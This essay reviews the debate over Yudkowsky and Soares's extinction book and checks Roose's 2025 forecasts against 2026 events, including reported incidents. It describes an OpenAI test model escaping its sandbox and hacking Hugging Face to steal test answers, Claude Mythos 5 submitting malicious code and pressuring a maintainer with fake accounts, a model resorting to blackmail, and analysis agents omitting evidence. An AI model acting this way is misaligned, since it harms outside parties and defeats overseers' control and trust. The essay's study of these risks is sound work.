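Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* is much more optimistic. He wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human-level intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". He acknowledged that alignment was unsolved and suggested solving it first, so that developers can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what people collectively want, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Piper objected in The Argument that nothing in the essay suggests OpenAI will finish the first step before it builds superintelligence.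 That is a fair reading, because Altman puts alignment before wide distribution but doesn't say whether it must come before building. The following month Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that it would raise "novel safety concerns".

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had already signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Their words are weak evidence of how large the danger is, because a chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Piper complains that company leaders promise superintelligence when they are raising money and then assure Congress that regulation would be premature. Still, their statements make it hard to dismiss the subject as Yudkowsky's private obsession. The companies mostly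 accept that there is a risk, but they disagree with him about its size and about whether they should be the ones to take it. Piper writes that some of them think superintelligence is inevitable and that they had better be the ones to build it.

### Is extinction nearly certain?

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Lawfare's review of the book, Kraus (2025) asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before superintelligence arrives. Everyone dies only if all three answers are bad. To illustrate, if each answer has an 80 percent chance of being bad, given that the earlier ones were, the overall chance is about 51 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would require a little above 98 percent for each. Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds most of the book's argument persuasive, accepts the book's title with "probably"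 added before "dies".

On alignment, the sharpest criticism came from the founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up with an interest in the answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the comparison between training and evolution fails. Evolution can only select genes, which don't store what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every number in the network directly, so they think it is more like a human upbringing. A person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. This is a strong objection to the book's main analogy, although a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped to absorb the norms of a group, and a neural network doesn't.

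They also object that the book offers almost no experimental evidence. Its online supplement does list six cases, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users into delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviours are recognisably human, and rare. They are right that blackmail isn't alien, but this weakens the case for danger less than they suppose. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

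The dispute about evidence is harder to settle. Millions of people use friendly chatbots every day, but Yudkowsky and Soares say this proves little, because companies train the models to sound friendly whatever is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues say the same reasoning could justify suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. But the colleague, unlike a chatbot, hasn't been trained for months to behave that way. Behaviour that appears despite training reveals more than behaviour that training rewards. But if good behaviour counts for almost nothing and every lapse counts in full, an estimate of the danger can only go up.

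Clara Collier argues in Asterisk that the book leaves out its most important premise. She thinks its conclusion requires a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from AI that is weaker than people to AI that is far stronger, and she finds only two sentences about this in the introduction. Without the jump, she argues, researchers would get more than one chance to learn from their mistakes. She also notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to design AI by hand. The conclusion can therefore hardly depend on the fact that companies now grow AI instead.

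Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't require a fast takeoff. The online supplement makes a similar point with a story about enslaved dragons who, however slowly they grow up, will one day look at each other, nod and roast their masters. Barnett and colleagues counter that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AI to spend a long time at a similar stage. Yudkowsky is right that slow progress doesn't remove the danger, since there will still be a first system strong enough to win. But the more closely that system resembles the one before it, the more useful the earlier tests are. His reply therefore supports the claim that superintelligence is dangerous much better than the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

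AI might also do some of the alignment research, which Kraus considers perhaps the best reason for hope. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus calls the second claim bold. It would need to hold even for partial ideas that researchers could test on weaker systems, and the book doesn't establish that it does.

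Reviewers differ most about whether a hostile superintelligence would win. Kraus thinks it might be stopped by better security at AI companies and biology labs, cheap AI monitors that read its messages, or opposition from billions of other AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another against people. Aaronson, who otherwise thinks events have supported Yudkowsky, is sceptical of the self-replicating nanotechnology and suspects there would be practical bottlenecks. Piper doesn't share these doubts and compares human plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a raid on the cookies. She adds that even a perfect plan would fail because people wouldn't follow it. This last point is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on assumptions about nanotechnology.

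Transformer asked why an AI with different goals would bother to exterminate humanity, given that humans keep monkeys around. A commenter there replied that humans have endangered more than half of all primate species, largely by clearing their forests. That supports the book's claim that indifference is enough to kill, but doesn't show that nobody would survive.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this whole view of AI in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. Inventors may move quickly, they argue, but businesses and institutions take decades to change how they work, and are slowest where mistakes could kill people. They expect people to stay in control through ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They would rather make society more resilient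 than restrict who may build AI, because they think restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

This explains well why a hospital won't let a chatbot run its wards next year. It is less reassuring about the book's scenario, in which the AI escapes from the company that trained it and doesn't wait for customers to adopt it, because slow adoption protects people only if an AI needs their cooperation to become powerful. Kraus complains that in the book's story nobody tests the AI properly, no meaningful regulation exists and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague, although the world would probably have had years of alarming incidents by then. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim that Kraus says would need a book of its own.

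### Would a smaller risk justify a shutdown?

Even if Yudkowsky is wrong that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, he could still be right that companies should stop building it. If it had a 5 percent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be about 415 million. No regulator would license a drug or an aircraft with that level of risk. Piper, who finished the book still unsure whether alignment is possible, concludes that nobody should be building superintelligence and that a democratic society shouldn't allow it. She explains Yudkowsky's own reasoning with the example of an aeroplane that has a 50-50 chance of crashing, which should be grounded before the engineers run their tests.

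Engineers can inspect a grounded plane, but according to Collier, most people who work on AI safety believe they can learn useful things from increasingly capable systems at an acceptable risk. If they are right, a shutdown would also stop some of the work that could make superintelligence safe. Even if p(doom) is high, the value of a halt depends on how much it would reduce the danger. Collier therefore doesn't treat the book's errors as minor. In her view, the strict limits on chips follow from particular beliefs, such as that danger will come from a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter, and people who reject those beliefs should want different policies.

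Many who took the risk seriously did not fully endorse Yudkowsky's remedy. Aaronson thinks a reader who agrees with even a quarter of the book should be convinced that governments need to be more cautious, but the measures he names are safety and transparency rules and more alignment research. Kraus says that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high and that less drastic measures than a ban could prove valuable. Transformer agrees that companies must at some point stop advancing towards superintelligence, but objects that the book never shows why its measures are better than the alternatives.

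The researchers in the 2023 survey were also divided. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 percent chose slower, 27 percent the current pace and 38 percent faster. Fewer than 5 percent chose "much slower", the option closest to a halt. Yet 70 percent wanted society to prioritize safety research more than it did. Most of the researchers evidently did not think a 5 percent risk of extinction was a reason to slow down.

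Mowshowitz, who thinks the book is probably right about extinction, did not endorse an immediate shutdown either. He wanted governments to start building the means to negotiate and enforce a treaty, so that they could halt AI development if they had to. Piper supported an international agreement but doubted that the world would give up AI's promised wealth without proof that superintelligence was possible, near and impossible to control. She wrote that waiting for that proof would be too dangerous if a company could stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she found that scenario the weakest part of the book's argument.

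## The article's judgements after the events of 2026

Roose's forecasts in the profile were mostly about politics. He expected that there would be no shutdown without an obvious catastrophe first, that the government in Washington would want AI to go faster, and that there was essentially no chance of a treaty. All three forecasts still held in early December 2026. His view of the public mood held up less well. He had thought the risks were too abstract to compete with products people used every day, but they became much less abstract in the summer of 2026.

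### The attack on Hugging Face

Roose was also right about the public mood at first. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast episode about Soares, describes how people went from signing open letters about extinction to planning their children's birthday parties with AI.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI system had broken into some of its computers. It did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the system was its own. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. The model got out of its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

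Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later found that roughly 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the summary in *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Press accounts often say that all 1,200 took part. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that the agents began probing Hugging Face on 13 May and that the company had to rebuild about a third of its systems.

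Muncaster (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, that OpenAI had called the incident a "warning shot". According to Cross, the company also slowed its research. Linford (2026) notes in *OpenAI opens a window onto AI's hidden misbehavior* that in September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases it had not reported before.

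None of this amounted to a shutdown, so the summer fits Roose's forecast that one would require an obvious catastrophe. The known harm was damaged computer systems. Some people who want a pause set a similar bar. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) advises campaigners to lobby Congress or the Trump administration for a pause only if an incident about ten times as severe happens within six months, and otherwise to focus on the AI companies and the state of California.

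The word "obvious" matters as much as "catastrophe". The agents started in May, but the public didn't hear about the attack until July, and investigators made some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. If policy changes only after a disaster, it matters a lot how soon the company responsible discloses it.

Both sides can also use the attack as evidence about the danger itself. It supports Yudkowsky's view because breaking into another company was a means to a better test score, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But it also supports Kraus and Collier, who had argued that the world would see alarming failures, and learn from them, before anyone built a superintelligence. People survived this failure and could study it. One part of the investigation is less encouraging for Kraus's hope that cheap AI monitors might catch a misbehaving system.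 The investigators used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with the analysis, and those agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and stated conclusions too confidently.

In a second incident that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model was being tested with internet access and no cyber safeguards. The institute says no harm resulted. When its staff replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

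That result is directly relevant to Yudkowsky's claim, made to Roose on the podcast, that training a system to talk a certain way is different from getting it to act that way. Newer Claude models attacked less, as someone who thinks alignment is making progress would predict. Their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they treated as real.

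### Washington

The administration did not turn against AI after the summer. Linford reports that in mid-September it rejected calls to force a safety pause. On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Despite its name, the accord is not specifically about superintelligence as Yudkowsky uses the word. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use it.

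Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). It said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These steps are modest, but they are more than readers would have expected from Roose's description of Washington. They also allow the companies to develop AI as fast as possible, because an auditor can report on a training run without being able to stop it.

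Dario Amodei proposed a law in November that would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was trying to get rules written in its own favour. Axios reported the exchange in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion has some basis, since a rich company can afford audits and delays better than a new competitor can. But the plan is for frontier labs, and it would delay Anthropic's own models too. The objection also has no bearing on whether the training is dangerous, so the law could still be needed even if it benefited Anthropic.

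Roose's judgement of Washington therefore largely stands. He wrote as though only a change of president might make a treaty thinkable, and he doubted it even then. But the president in office when he wrote has since accepted some oversight, at least formally.

### A slowdown, and no treaty

Roose didn't foresee how many people inside the industry would soon ask for a way to slow AI development. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Mowshowitz had wanted a similar means of slowing down in 2025.

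On 12 September 2026, exactly a year after the Times published its profile, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Ferguson, 2026, *AIpocalypse Now*). He wanted outside evaluators based inside every leading AI company, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. *Two labs urge a slowdown as the power to check spreads* (Linford, 2026) adds that Amodei promised evaluators permanent access to Anthropic and that Altman called it "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public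 in 2026, partly because of safety.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November. Besides the power to block training, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but said he opposes a general pause.

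This is a fairly gentle slowdown. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop training more powerful systems for as long as it takes, while Amodei wants companies to keep developing them with more checks along the way. Which position makes sense depends on how close researchers are to solving alignment. If they are close, an extra ninety days per model could be very valuable, but if they have no workable approach, the extra time will mostly delay dangerous capabilities.

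Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wants something between the two. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. He argues that a company with weak security can't safely slow down later, because a rival could steal its models and race ahead. He admits that few people share this view. Unlike a treaty, his pause would not need a government. He thinks it is reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agrees to it.

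No government appears to be negotiating a shutdown treaty, but researchers now discuss one as something the world may need. In a November debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. Erdil is one of the three Mechanize founders who wrote the sharpest attack on the book.

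Roose has been right about the treaty for almost fifteen months, but that is weak support for "essentially no chance". Even if the true chance were 10 percent a year, there would most likely be no treaty by now.

### Higher estimates, but not certainty

In the profile, Roose was the "tame moderate" and Yudkowsky held the extreme position. During 2026, several people with inside knowledge of the industry adopted views between the two, or said publicly that they already held such views.

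Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that its products could destroy humankind by 2030. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. Roose's 5 to 10 percent was for a catastrophe of any kind, so Hubinger gave a higher figure for a worse outcome.

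Christiano's estimates are more detailed. He used to run the alignment team at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and later was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of AI taking over within a year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), he put it near 50 percent over three years if the companies take no proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, likewise treats the 50 percent estimate as conditional on the industry pressing ahead as fast as possible.

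| Who | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | 1 year | Developers go at full speed without precautions | "Significantly more than" 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | 3 years | Companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |

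Christiano also saw maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, which helps to separate the two parts of a p(doom). If only a superintelligence could take over, a 10 percent chance of takeover implies about a 30 percent chance that a superintelligence built in that year would take over. The figure would be higher at full speed, because he puts the takeover risk above 10 percent in that case. These numbers are rough, and a takeover might not kill everyone. Still, 30 percent is six times the median that AI researchers gave in 2023 for an extremely bad outcome once machines outdo people at every task, and far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

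Christiano's reasoning is closer to Yudkowsky's than his number is. He thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and Patel says Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that hope in their book, and much of their disagreement with Christiano is about this.

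Much of what changed in 2026 was about timing. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which Jurkovic takes as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. The AI Futures Project responded by making its forecasts much earlier, and its forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. Even Erdil, who doesn't expect full automation until around 2040, gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

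Shorter timelines raise a p(doom) estimate even if superintelligence is thought to be no deadlier than before. They also eliminate most of the two decades of safety research that some researchers in the 2023 survey may have been counting on.

Yudkowsky is still an outlier in his confidence. None of the estimates above approaches 99 percent, and two of the highest apply only if companies race. But his view that the people building AI might kill everyone now looks less eccentric, because some of those people now say the same.

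### Different readings of the same events

On 16 September Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien marked a year since the book's publication with a LessWrong post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). They wrote that they were giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They listed admirers as varied as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and noted that Congressman Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress in January.

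They begin their account of the year with agents that could automate hours of programming, then describe Anthropic's discovery in March that a new model could hack at the level of a nation state, and finally the escaped agents of the summer. They say OpenAI came only "kinda-sorta clean" in July. Borrowing a description from Patel, they write of successive AI "civilizations" whose members cheated together on tasks, acquired resources, anointed leaders and investigated their own mortality. Their theory predicts the acquisition of resources. But "civilizations" is more loaded than the evidence requires, and some of the behaviour, such as debating and choosing leaders, looks rather human. Barnett and colleagues had already made that point in objecting to the book's "alien drives".

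Jerry Kaplan, who earned his doctorate in AI in 1979 and teaches at Stanford, thinks talk of extinction is "complete and absolute nonsense". In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an interview with Lehmann (2026), he mocks the fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. Yudkowsky doesn't hold that view, and his argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goal. Kaplan is more persuasive on what people should do now. He considers agents more serious than chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but not bite, and he wants attention on near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability. The Hugging Face attack was at least a problem of that kind.

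Other critics looked at who was giving the warnings. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for executives because it distracts from harms people already know about. She finds the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Roose put a similar question to Yudkowsky about present harms, and Lennard is right that a warning about the future can crowd out complaints about the present. Her account of motives fits Yudkowsky badly, since he wants to close the industry's most important line of business. It fits the executives better, though not perfectly, since Lennard herself notes that AI shares had fallen during the alarm.

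Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, also suspects misdirection, but his better complaint is that Altman and Amodei talk like passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. They run the companies, and each could slow his own without waiting for a law. Amodei's later six-week delay is a partial answer. Barrett also offers slight evidence against Roose's view that the risks were too abstract for ordinary people. At a meeting with their congresswoman in suburban New Jersey, his neighbours asked about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world. People who go to such meetings follow the news more closely than most, so the anecdote can't show how widespread the worry was.

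*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) complains that Coxon and Hubinger offered round numbers without evidence, and that journalists repeated the numbers without asking for any. The complaint about journalists is fair, and it also applies to Roose's own figure, which was based on vibes. But Jones also writes that there is no evidence of AI improving itself, and METR published its assessment of Anthropic eight days after Jones's piece appeared.

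### Roose after the Times

Roose has since left The New York Times. He and Casey Newton gave up *Hard Fork* and founded Machine Gods Media, which they own equally. Flynn and Fischer report in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show* (2026) that the company's first programme, *Machine Gods*, would start in October as a twice-weekly video show and podcast distributed by the public broadcaster NPR. Roose's book about the race to build superintelligence, *The AGI Chronicles*, came out on 6 October. Three days later, KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) introduced a radio interview about the book by saying that the world seemed to be "waking up" to warnings that rogue AI could kill everyone.

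He calls the new show's approach "AI realism", meaning it presents AI as a path to neither utopia nor catastrophe. "We are not doomers," he told Flynn and Fischer. "We are not accelerationists. We are journalists." In NPR's announcement (2026), he says that most coverage of AI is "either cheerleading or doomsaying". He doesn't give a new p(doom) or mention Yudkowsky in either place.

This is much the position he took in the profile, and it is sensible for a reporter who doesn't know what will happen. Its weakness is that the midpoint between two extreme predictions is also a prediction and needs just as much evidence. In 2025 Roose thought there was up to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and a realist who still believes that would have to tell his audience so fairly often.
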